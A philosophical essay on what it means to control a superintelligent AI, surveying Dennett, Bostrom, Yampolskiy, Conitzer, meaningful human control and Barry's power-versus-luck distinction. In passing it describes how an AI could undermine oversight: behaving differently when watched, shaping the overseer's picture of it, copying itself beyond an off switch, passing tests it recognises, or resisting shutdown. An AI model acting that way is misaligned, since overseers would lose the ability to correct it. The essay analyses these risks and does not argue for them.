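# What "Control" Means When the Controlled Agent Is More Intelligent Than the Controller

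## What it means to control something, and why superintelligence makes it unclear

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of how people could direct or restrain a machine more intelligent than they are. Researchers have treated it mostly as a technical problem of how to confine such a machine, which goals to give it, and how to make sure that someone can switch it off. But it is also unclear what "control" means here, because people use the word for several different relations between a controller and a thing. These relations nearly always occur together in the control of cars and boilers, so people have little reason to distinguish them. When a machine is more intelligent than its operators, some of the relations can hold without the others, so two people who disagree about whether anyone could control it may have different relations in mind.

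A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. Published definitions differ slightly. The mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described one that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, quotes both and notes that under either definition the machine is more intelligent than any human. These definitions compare the machine with individual people. They don't establish how it would fare against a large institution with good tools, which is probably what would try to control it.

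### A prohibition that turns on one word

In October 2025 a coalition of scientists, former officials, religious leaders and entertainers signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the news on 22 October using the same wording. Neither the demand nor the paragraph of context above it defines "controllably".

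The omission matters because signatories seem to read the word differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release on the launch, collects some of their remarks. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If he is right, scientists can never reach the required consensus and the prohibition is permanent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the text was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which makes sense only if some system could meet the requirement. Jon Wolfsthal, who has served on the US National Security Council staff, wanted assurance that the technology "cannot escape human control", while Prince Harry spoke of how wisely we steer. An AI confined to a sealed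 building could still ignore every instruction, so preventing escape is not enough to let people steer it.

A commentator quoted in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter called "controllable" the key word, because a superintelligence might "fly off the handle" and leave its makers unable to do anything about it. This is another meaning of control, the power to intervene after something has gone wrong. The institute also released a national US poll in which 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but we can't tell from the result which kind of control they had in mind.

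### What people ordinarily mean by control

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, Daniel Dennett gave a definition of control that fits most everyday cases: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Someone who can only make a model aeroplane turn left does not control it, because they can't choose among its normal states. Control doesn't require making the aeroplane do things it doesn't normally do. *Autonomy, Freedom and Control*, an essay that builds on Dennett's later work, describes a robot arm with five degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in five independent ways. An operator who can set four of the five has only partial control of the arm.

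Control is more than causing something to happen. Dennett (2019) illustrated this by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot change its path after firing. A drone pilot sees where the drone is going and corrects its course as it flies.

Engineers build that correction into machines and call it feedback control. A device repeatedly measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target value, and acts to shrink the difference. Control theory, the mathematics of such devices, also distinguishes two kinds of control. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of formal limits, defines output controllability as the ability to control what a system puts out and state controllability as the ability to control its inner condition. A controller cannot control the inner condition unless it can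 also infer that condition from the system's inputs and outputs.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's own general definition says that A controls B when A can influence B so as to reach the states that A desires. By "state" they mean the condition of the universe, whereas Dennett's definition concerns the state of B itself. The difference is small for a boiler but large for an AI. An operator might be able to start and stop a program at will, yet be unable to direct what it does to the world while it runs. Another might get every result she asks for from a system whose internal workings she could not set or even read. Brcic and Yampolskiy also caution that control does not suffice for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves. This bears on the 2025 statement, which puts "safely" and "controllably" side by side.

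Command within organisations is another familiar form of control. A general gives an order, and officers and soldiers understand it, mostly accept it, and pass it on. tsvibt (2022), writing on the Alignment Forum, describes this kind of chain as transmission, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. X's control therefore depends on Y. Armies and companies secure Y's cooperation with pay, loyalty and the threat of punishment, and they hold superiors answerable for what their subordinates do. A superior can be blamed without having had much influence. Eichman (2005), in *Looking for Control*, notes that commanding officers can bear responsibility for their subordinates' acts even where nothing the officer did caused those acts.

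### The common schema, and where it breaks

These senses of control share four elements: a controller with a wish, a channel through which the controller exerts influence, a thing the influence acts on, and a range of circumstances in which the influence works. The wish sets the standard of success. In Shepherd's account of intentional action, an agent succeeds when what it does matches what it intended. The range of circumstances distinguishes control from luck. Usher (2018), in *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, treats control as the ability to hold a course and reach a goal despite varied obstacles, so a driver who arrives only because the road happened to be empty has shown little control.

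Philosophers disagree about whether a controller must also be able to bring about the opposite outcome. Eichman quotes Zimmerman's definition, on which a person controls an event only if he can both bring it about and prevent it. Usher discusses an example from John Martin Fischer that supports the opposing view. A driver decides to turn right and does so smoothly, unaware that a steering fault would have stopped her from turning left. Fischer holds that she guided the car and is responsible for the turn. Both philosophers are concerned with moral responsibility, and for that purpose Fischer may well be right. But Dennett's "whichever" implies Zimmerman's requirement, and a passenger who wanted to know whether the car was safe on a road with left turns would apply the same requirement.

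A thermostat fits the schema easily. The householder wants the room at 20 degrees and sets the dial. A sensor reads the temperature, and the device compares the reading with the setting and switches the boiler on or off. The circumstances in which this control works are ordinary weather. In a severe enough frost, control reaches its limit, and the room stays cold even though the boiler runs all night.

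With AI, the AI takes the boiler's place and the overseer takes the householder's. The overseer is the person or group whose control over the AI is in question. It might be a developer, a customer, a government or humanity at large, and one of them may control the AI while another does not. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* describes a teenager who uses an old laptop every day while intruders record her through its camera and microphone. She owns and operates the laptop, but the intruders also have a good deal of control over it without her knowledge.

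If the AI can plan, model its overseer and affect what the overseer thinks, we can no longer safely assume several things that were true of the boiler.

- **The response to a signal is fixed.** A boiler reacts to the current in the wire whoever sent it and why. An AI with a model of its overseer can respond to the reason behind an instruction, or to whether anyone is watching. Its behaviour under test is then weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.
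- **The controller sees the true state of the thing.** In the cybernetic account at Principia Cybernetica Web, control runs one way because the controlled system can act on the controller only by changing the controller's picture of it. For a boiler that picture is one number. When an AI writes the reports and recommendations that make up the picture, the same path is wide enough to change what the overseer does next, and influence starts to run backwards.
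- **The wish comes from outside.** No boiler has ever talked a householder into preferring 15 degrees. An AI that people consult on what to want might do something of the kind.
- **The circumstances do not move.** A boiler does not look for the weather in which its thermostat fails. A planning system could bring about the situation in which the overseer's channel no longer works, for instance by running a copy of itself on a second computer, out of reach of the first one's off switch.

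Commands also become harder to enforce. Rudnick reports Dennett's argument that nobody could penalize an AI for breaking a promise if it had copies of its mind in many locations, because prison and death would not threaten it.

A superintelligence would not necessarily exploit these openings, and it might leave all of them alone if its aims never conflicted with its overseer's. But the overseer's assurance has to come at least partly from what the AI is trying to do, whereas the householder's comes from how boilers work.

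### From Turing's warning to Bostrom's control problem

In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, though no such machines existed yet. In a radio talk the same year, he imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that humans would still feel humbled as a species. Turing was already distinguishing between ruling over machines and being able to turn them off, and he could imagine people keeping that ability while losing their standing.

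In his 1960 article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, considered machines so fast, and with effects so hard to reverse, that their users could not interfere in time. He argued that anyone who starts such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the purpose they really want. Later, in *God & Golem, Inc.*, he asked whether a creator can lose a game to its own creation. As *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* explains his reasoning, a program without a human-like mind can learn to beat the person who wrote it if all the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous measure ranks them as better or worse, and the program can adjust its moves to score higher.

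Bostrom gave the control problem its usual name and formulation. He asks how the sponsor of a project to build superintelligence can ensure that the result realises the sponsor's goals. He divides the possible answers into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example by confining it to an isolated computer ("boxing"), stunting its abilities, or fitting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants, so that it does not want to do harm.

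Bostrom had reason to put confining an AI and choosing its motives under one heading, since either might serve the sponsor, but they give the overseer very different relations to the AI. An overseer who confines an AI relies on the confinement to hold, whatever the AI's aims. An AI with well-chosen motives may be unconfined, and the overseer may be unable to stop it once it is running. Researchers now mostly discuss motives under the name "alignment", which means that the AI's aims fit those of its overseer. An aligned AI may share the overseer's present values, or it may want whatever the overseer wants, even as those wants change. An observer could not tell these two AIs apart as long as the overseer's wishes stayed the same.

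Rudnick's argument that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible shows how much depends on which sense of "control" is used. He takes a solution to the control problem to be something that lets people limit what the AI can do. His crucial premise is that whoever limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. Humans are by definition less intelligent, so they cannot limit it. He grants that the premise is false as a general rule about control. A parasitic fungus, for example, makes ants climb and bite onto leaves by acting on their muscles, although it is less intelligent than they are. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, but admits that the reason they would be special is unknown. He supports the restricted premise by comparison with chess, where nobody beats the program AlphaZero in a fair game. But he also allows that a person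 might win if they had days for each move and the program had only minutes. The builders of an AI likewise have some influence over the conditions under which it starts.

Suppose people give a goal to an AI while it is still weak, and the AI keeps that goal as it improves itself because any replacement looks worse when judged by its current goal. Rudnick takes an example from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi would not press a button that made him stop wanting to be peaceful. The AI would still have its original goal when it became superintelligent, so less intelligent people would have shaped its conduct. Bostrom would count that as a success of motivation selection. Rudnick classes it as insignificant control, because control worth having would let people limit the AI's actions for as long as it exists, not just at the start. The two could therefore agree on every fact about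 the AI and still disagree about whether anyone controls it.

Some writers use "control problem" even more loosely. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reproduces researcher Daniel Dewey's definition of it as the problem of understanding and managing the risks that superintelligent systems pose. A government could manage those risks without controlling a superintelligence, by never building one.

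The question of whether humans could control a superintelligence contains several others. When the overseer gives an order, must the AI follow the literal words, do what the overseer meant, or do what would be good for the overseer? Would the outcome have been different if the overseer had wanted something else? If the overseer changes their mind, will the AI accept correction (a disposition researchers call corrigibility)? Who really decides when the AI holds most of the information? Did the overseer's wishes form independently of the AI, or did the AI help to form them? Can a slower and simpler mind steer a faster one at all? Governments that now write of "loss of control" also need to know which of these relations has to fail before control counts as lost.

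## Following the order, the intention or the interest

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control, from obeying an order literally to acting without one. It illustrates them with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the car treats as binding | What the car decides |
|---|---|---|---|
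| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | The words of the order | Almost nothing |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The order, read with common sense about safety | When and where to stop |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the first rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet | The purpose it attributes to the passenger | What the order was for, and how to serve that purpose |
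| Delegated | Drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would do the passenger good | Its own judgement of what is good for the passenger | Everything, including the destination |

Under explicit control, the passenger has to think of everything, such as whether a lorry is close behind. Implicit control, as Brcic and Yampolskiy define it, adds common sense as a safety layer that may slightly reword the request. Aligned control adds a guess about why the passenger made the request, and the guess can be wrong. If he shouted because he had seen an injured cyclist, pulling onto the shoulder would serve him better than carrying on to the rest stop.

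"Aligned" has a narrower meaning here than in most writing about AI, since it concerns the intention behind a particular order. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of loss of control on the four kinds, and renames this one "intention-based control" to avoid confusion.

"Delegated" is an odd name for the last kind of control, because nobody in the example delegated anything. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, points out that most people let Google Maps choose their route, then asks whether they would let a car choose their destination. She is discussing the principle that humans should choose whether to delegate and should set the objectives themselves. A passenger who says "take me somewhere that will do me good" has at least chosen to delegate, but Yampolskiy's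 passenger hasn't, and Yampolskiy says the AI is in control in that case.

There are also options between guessing what someone meant and deciding what is good for them. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of the paper, mentions a longer list by Gabriel, in which an AI might follow a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences or well-being. Revealed preferences are what people's choices show they want, and informed preferences are what they would want if they knew more. A car that followed revealed preferences might drive its passenger to the pub he visits every Friday. One that followed informed preferences might take him to the gym, because he would want to go there if he had read his cardiologist's report. That choice still depends on what he would want, whereas a car that followed only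 his well-being would not have to consider his wants.

### What the overseer gives up

Yampolskiy argues that people lose control and gain safety as they move from explicit towards delegated control, which leaves humanity "either protected or respected, but not both". Explicit control leaves people in charge, and people give ambiguous, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. If the AI makes the decisions instead, bad orders can no longer do harm, because no orders have any effect, including good ones. Implicit and aligned control fall in between, and in his view they guarantee neither control nor safety.

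Refusing an order sometimes makes people safer at the expense of the overseer's control. A car that refuses to drive into a crowd takes control away from a passenger who wants to kill people. But often the overseer gives up very little. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" at a green light just as a driver runs the red. By staying put, the dog disobeys the order but follows the owner's intention, which was to cross safely. The same paper assumes a chain of command through which the user can override a machine's objection. With an override, the owner also keeps the final decision, and he has to choose between control and safety only if he still wants to cross in front of the car.

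Yampolskiy's description of delegated control as a "safety nightmare" also makes it hard to believe that people who give up all control would get safety in return. He is referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more the people we wished we were. The AI would serve this improved humanity, which Yampolskiy labels H<sub>10000000</sub>, and its wishes might horrify present-day humanity, H<sub>0</sub>. For instance, the improved humanity might conclude that nobody should have children.

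He then argues more generally that a superintelligent adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful, and that one with better values would leave us neither safe nor in control, because its values would differ from ours. The first claim is wrong, because an adviser can share our values and still know more than we do. For example, a harbour pilot who wants exactly what the captain wants is still useful because she knows where the rocks are.

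Another trade-off in the paper is more convincing. Yampolskiy says that as a system becomes more capable, it acts more on its own and people control it less, so they might accept a less capable system to keep some control. The car is a small example of this. It is more useful when it can work out that its passenger needs a toilet, but it can do that only if he lets it interpret him.

*Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by von Wendt and Ellen, summarizes Yampolskiy's paper. One commenter on the summary objected that Yampolskiy argues only about the two extremes and dismisses everything between them. He does say less about the middle, partly because he wants to show that nobody can have control and safety together "with 100% certainty". A car that misjudged one stop in a million would fail that standard, as would a car that misjudged every stop, but the difference would matter a great deal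 to an overseer deciding whether to use the car.

### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy also offers a proof against explicit control, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A person gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it disobeys, because that is what the order requires. If it disobeys, it fails to carry out the order. Either way it has not followed an explicit order, so the person's explicit control is incomplete.

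The proof depends on what explicit control requires. If it requires the AI to satisfy every order a person can utter, then a single order that no behaviour satisfies shows that explicit control is impossible. "Disobey!" is such an order if it applies to itself. If it applies only to the person's other orders, there is no paradox, and the AI can comply by ignoring later orders.

Yampolskiy says that his paradox differs from an order that can't be fulfilled, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The two do fail for different reasons, since the triangle order isn't about obedience, but it would refute the same definition just as well. Ask Philosopher's *‘Ignore all rules’ paradox* (2016) groups "Ignore all the rules" with "Find me a square circle", as commands that nobody can obey because of their logical structure. A natural repair is to require obedience only to orders that some behaviour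 would satisfy. This removes both counterexamples, and the proof does not apply to "Please stop the car!"

The same reasoning applies to people. A sergeant who orders a private to disobey him will not get what he literally asked for, but he still controls the private, who will march and halt when told to. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept this in their later survey, where they write that the proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for a person's attempt to control herself. They list the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions".

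The argument adds nothing about superintelligence in particular, because none of its steps depends on how intelligent the AI is. The AI only has to be able to receive an order about its own orders, which a private can do but a boiler can't. Greater intelligence would probably help, because a clever subordinate would recognise the order as a joke or a test and ask what the sergeant really wanted.

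A debate about a different impossibility proof concerned the same step from "every" to "any". Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no one can ensure the safety of a superintelligence, because no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the existential risk research centre CSER, accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement either, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can design particular programs to be predictable, though the reply allows that complex programs may still surprise their makers in practice. Likewise, if there are orders that no one can follow, this does not show that an AI will mishandle the orders people actually give, though it might do so for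 other reasons.

### Options the overseer has no words for

In the car example, the passenger could have named every place where the car might stop. If he dislikes the rest stop, he can say "on the shoulder, now" and settle the disagreement. A far more capable AI might have options that its overseer has no concepts for, and the overseer could not address those by wording the order more carefully.

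In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a volume on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether any way of aligning a superintelligence would be good for us. He assumes that we could align it in whatever way we chose, and sets aside whether it would want to follow instructions. A human author can't give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he uses an analogy in which ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests. The humans do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", which may differ from what humans would consider good care of ants.

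Writers on AI usually use ants to illustrate indifference. Stephen Hawking, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), compared humanity to an anthill in a valley that an engineer floods for a hydroelectric project, despite having nothing against ants. In Conitzer's scenario, the humans are devoted to the ants, but things still go badly.

He tells the story through seven imaginary memoirs by these humans. In four of them, the humans limit their actions to what the ants can understand, and disease kills the ants.

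- In one, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never develop a theory of infection, so when ants start dying they have no idea what to do.
- In another they study in their spare time and identify the fungus responsible, but go on performing only the same tasks as before.
- Elsewhere they may act on their theories as long as the ants can recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but an antifungal is forbidden.
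- They may also be limited to giving information, like an AI that only answers questions. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infectious disease.

Letting the humans act as they see fit can still harm the ants, although it would seem better. In another memoir, the humans have this freedom, but they also get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants, planning to spear them at the last moment, and sometimes they are too slow. The ants would have preferred to have no humans at all if they had understood this, but nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is, even afterwards.

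The ants want the colony to survive, so they already want what the antifungal would achieve, even though they can't conceive of an antifungal. People accept this kind of help all the time. A patient who wants to live, for example, consents to an operation she couldn't describe. But if the ants permit actions they don't understand, they permit the farm as well as the antifungal, and they can't tell which one they are getting. Forbidding such actions would mean losing the antifungal. An order to protect the colony doesn't settle this, because the humans on the farm might claim to be protecting it.

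The remaining two memoirs concern what the ants want, and the ants' intentions don't cover every case here either. In the first, the Ant Hill is sacred and the humans may do anything except alter it. They fill Mars with laboratories and take over other planets to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is. Perhaps the ants would have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. Their concept of a hill doesn't settle this, because they never had to decide how much a hill could change and still be a hill. A concept may also refer to nothing real, as in Conitzer's example of people who care what happens to ghosts and an AI that has worked out that ghosts don't exist.

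In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour. It decides to send some ants off at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster, though its members disagree about this. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would have to be different from existing ants. If the Council settled for maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

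This weakens Yampolskiy's distinction between aligned and delegated control. Aligned control needs an intention for the AI to discover. The passenger has a reason for shouting, which the car gets right or wrong. The ants have no intention about travel near the speed of light, so the Council has to supply one. Two equally devoted and careful councils could reach different decisions, and nothing in the ants' minds would show which was correct. An AI in that position would be exercising its own judgement about the overseer's interest, even if it described itself as following the overseer's wishes.

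Conitzer thinks that how much this should worry us depends partly on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are facts about right and wrong independent of anyone's opinion. If there are, a superintelligence may be better than we are at finding them, and we might be more comfortable leaving the decision to it. He also asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards. Even if the answers favoured leaving the decision to the AI, they would give people a reason to trust its judgement, which is different from having the AI follow theirs.

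### Asking, explaining and offering choices

A capable AI could ask instead of guessing. In a couple of seconds, the car could ask, "Do you need a toilet, or has something happened?" and get an answer from the one person who knows. When the options are unfamiliar, the AI could explain what each would lead to and let the overseer choose, without explaining how everything worked. The patient can decide without learning surgery if she knows her chances, how long she will be in pain and what she will be able to do afterwards.

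This is a good reply in many cases, and Conitzer's stories make it look weaker than it is because he stipulates that the ants can't understand infection. But humans have language and schools, and they regularly learn concepts that their grandparents lacked.

But it assumes that the overseer can understand, or learn to understand, every consequence that ought to affect the choice. The AI cannot solve this problem by explaining more. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it, which the listener can't follow. Any explanation simple enough for the listener is one of several that fit the same decision, and the AI can steer the listener by choosing among them. The patient can rely on a short account of her operation because she already understands pain and walking, which are most of what is at stake for her.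 An overseer could not rely on such an account if the plan also affected something that mattered to her but that she had no way to think about.

Conitzer considers the possibility that the gap will be small enough for asking to work. A superintelligence might understand each subject about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as a few generations of people could by working together. With a lot of effort and help, humans could still usefully take part in decisions. He is sceptical. Humans appeared only recently, so it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit of possible intelligence. He finds it more plausible that language and culture will let human understanding keep growing, but that would be enough only if people can eventually learn everything important. He offers quantum physics as some evidence that they can't, because after a century people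 still have little intuitive understanding of it.

That example also supports the other side. Physicists make accurate predictions with quantum mechanics and engineers build devices that rely on it, so people can evidently make good decisions about things they can't picture intuitively. Some decisions will require more understanding from an overseer than others, and nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's decisions would require more than people can reach. The overseer might not be able to tell during the conversation whether a decision is one of these. An explanation that left out something beyond her grasp could sound complete to her, just as the ants who learned where the predators were had no reason to suspect that there was also a fungus. Her questions would then be about the parts she had understood.

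## When the AI wants what its overseer wants

An overseer who can't fully check an AI's explanations might not need to if the AI wants what she wants. It could consider options she has no concepts for and choose the one she would choose if she understood them. Many people would say that such an AI is under her control, even if she never gives it an order. Others would say that she is just lucky to have it. They disagree about whether control requires more than a good match between what someone wants and what happens.

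### Control with nobody at the controls

The best argument for treating such a match as control comes from work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. Scholars and policy-makers widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to be in control.

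They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, however many devices and layers of software come between those people and the result. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, turn off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, but Federer went on to win this year's too. Your belief is true, but you don't know it, because your belief doesn't track the result: you would have held it even if he had lost. A weapon tracks its commander's reasons if it holds fire when there are children at the target, and would have behaved differently if the people there had been men carrying explosives.

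One test of control is whether the outcome would have been different if the overseer had wanted something different. By this test, causing a machine's behaviour is not enough to control it. A person with agoraphobia may accept that she ought to go out and help someone in the street, yet stay indoors. Her own mind causes her to stay, but it doesn't respond to the reasons she accepts. If control depends on responding to reasons, a very intelligent machine could be under more human control than a simple one, because it could detect more of what its users care about.

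The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although they all mean well, none of them meets the condition.

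A superintelligence might therefore do very well on tracking and badly on tracing, because it could respond to its overseer's reasons in fine detail while nobody could understand what it was capable of. A general deploying an autonomous drone already has to consider its range, its ability to comply with the law, its resistance to tampering and several other things, and it is doubtful that commanders can assess them all. So even on the account most favourable to shared values, those values alone would not give people meaningful control.

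The account also leaves open which people have control. The system need not follow its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently follows those of other people along the chain, such as designers or legislators. A self-driving car can be under meaningful human control while it obeys traffic laws against its passenger's wishes. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and the weapon does what she wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the unlawful attack as controlled.

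A further difficulty is that a "reason" can be either a fact, such as the presence of children, or something a person cares about. On this account, the system should respond to both. But imagine a weapon that cares about children independently of its commanders. It attacks only when no children are present, so it passes any test that varies only the facts. If its commanders stopped caring about children, it would behave the same way. We might be glad of that, but it would mean that the commanders' concern had never been what made the weapon hold fire.

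### Powerful or lucky

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck in a 1980 article, "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes his definition of power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. Luck is the probability of getting what one wants without trying, and decisiveness is the increase in that probability if one does try. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, but this makes it luckier than Costa Rica and no more powerful.

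In Barry's equation, success equals decisiveness plus luck, where success is how often one gets what one wants. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, gives a precise version. A voter is successful if the result is the one she voted for, and decisive if her vote was also crucial to it. Luck is then success without decisiveness, which the paper suggests might be better called "irrelevance".

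The following illustration applies the equation to an AI. Suppose that on each decision the AI follows its overseer's wish with probability r. Otherwise it follows its own wish, which happens to match hers with probability q. Her chance of getting her way is

success = r + (1 − r)q.

The outcome depends on the overseer's wish only when the AI follows it, so her decisiveness is r. The remaining (1 − r)q of her success is luck, so very different AIs can give her the same success.

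| r (decisiveness) | q (chance that the AI's own wish matches) | Success | What trying adds, r(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When r is 0 and q is 0.99, the overseer gets what she wants 99% of the time but controls nothing. The AI would have made the same choices if she had wanted the opposite each time or had been absent.

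The last column follows Barry's wording, in which decisiveness is the gain from trying. The gain can be small even when dependence is large. With r at 0.50 and q at 0.98, the outcome depends on the overseer's wish half the time, but trying raises her chance of success only from 98% to 99%, because the AI would usually have done what she wanted anyway. Dependence is the better measure of control here, since it doesn't shrink when the AI happens to agree with her. When r is 0, both measures are 0.

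A 99% match may not seem like luck, especially if the AI's developers worked for years to produce it. Political theorists have had a similar dispute about whether capitalists are lucky or powerful. Keith Dowding holds that capitalists are "systematically lucky", because the structure of society leads governments to serve capitalists' interests without capitalists having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that a regular correspondence between someone's interests and what happens can't plausibly be due to chance alone. Capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their business, since a government's electoral prospects depend on the economy. Past political choices also gave capitalists that position.

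The objection holds for the developers. If they could have given the AI different values, they were decisive when they trained it, and the match between its values and theirs is their achievement. But once the AI is running, they may be unable to change what it does. Most overseers will not even have influenced its training. A customer who buys the AI, or someone born thirty years after it was trained, benefits from a match she did nothing to bring about.

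The dispute about capitalists also shows that what looks like luck can be power. Politicians may favour business because they fear what it would do otherwise. Similarly, an AI might do what its overseer wants because it expects her to retrain it if it doesn't. She never has to intervene, so the AI seems simply to agree with her. But if her wishes changed, its behaviour would change too, so she has some control. Dowding distinguishes luck from power by asking whether the lucky party could respond if someone challenged its interests.

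Success may still matter more than decisiveness. *Success versus decisiveness* argues that voters have good reason to care more about getting the result they want than about whether their own vote produced it. An overseer might reasonably prefer an AI that ignores her but gives her what she wants 99% of the time to one that tries to obey but fails 10% of the time. She would, however, be relying on luck rather than control, because she could not keep q high or do anything about it if it fell.

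### Why good behaviour is not enough evidence

A record of perfect agreement doesn't help an overseer tell whether she has the AI in the top row of the table, which ignores her completely, or the one in the bottom row, which follows her wishes 99% of the time. Over 100 independent choices, the probability that she sees no disagreement is 0.99^100, or about 37%, for either AI.

Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem. After 10,000 choices the overseer would know her success rate quite precisely, but she could work out r from it only if she also knew q. If the AI's own wish were no better than a coin toss between two options, q would be 0.5 and twice the success rate would equal one plus r, so she could infer from a success rate of 99% that r was 98%. Voting researchers have long known a formula of the same form, and some concluded from it that success and decisiveness were practically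 the same thing. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally probable. Developers who build an AI to please its overseer try to make its wishes match hers as often as possible, so she can't assume that q is 0.5.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example from image recognition. A program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it classified new pictures without error. But it relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. More pictures of the same kind would not have exposed this, but a picture of a husky in snow would have, because the background would have suggested a wolf.

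The overseer's equivalent of the husky in the snow is a case where she wants something the AI would not have wanted by itself. She could look for such cases by asking for something eccentric, such as an orange garden shed. If the AI paints the shed orange, she has better evidence that it isn't ignoring her about sheds than years of agreement could have given her. But the illustration treats every choice as independent and alike, and actual disagreements probably come in clusters. An AI might agree with her about nearly everything that comes up in an ordinary year and disagree about whether she may ever shut it down. Its record could then stay perfect for much longer than the 37% figure would imply, and she would learn little about shutdown from the shed test. The AI might also paint the shed orange for reasons of its own if it recognised the request as a test.

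The overseer will have fewer chances to learn anything if the AI acts before she asks. *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction* (Van den Brink and Steffen, 2012) uses "success" only for a favourable outcome that a person tried to bring about, and "satisfaction" for any fulfilled desire. Its example of satisfaction without success is a person on a beach who wants to be rich but does nothing about it, until a seagull drops a diamond in his lap. An AI that anticipates its overseer's every wish gives her satisfaction without success, and because she never tries to get anything, she never finds out what would happen if she did.

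An AI's good behaviour can be evidence that it is under control if we also know something about what produces that behaviour. A householder trusts his thermostat partly because someone knows how thermostats work. Evidence about how developers trained an AI, or about the internal processes behind its choices, could in principle show whether it consults its overseer's wishes or merely agrees with them.

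### Two ways of wanting the same thing

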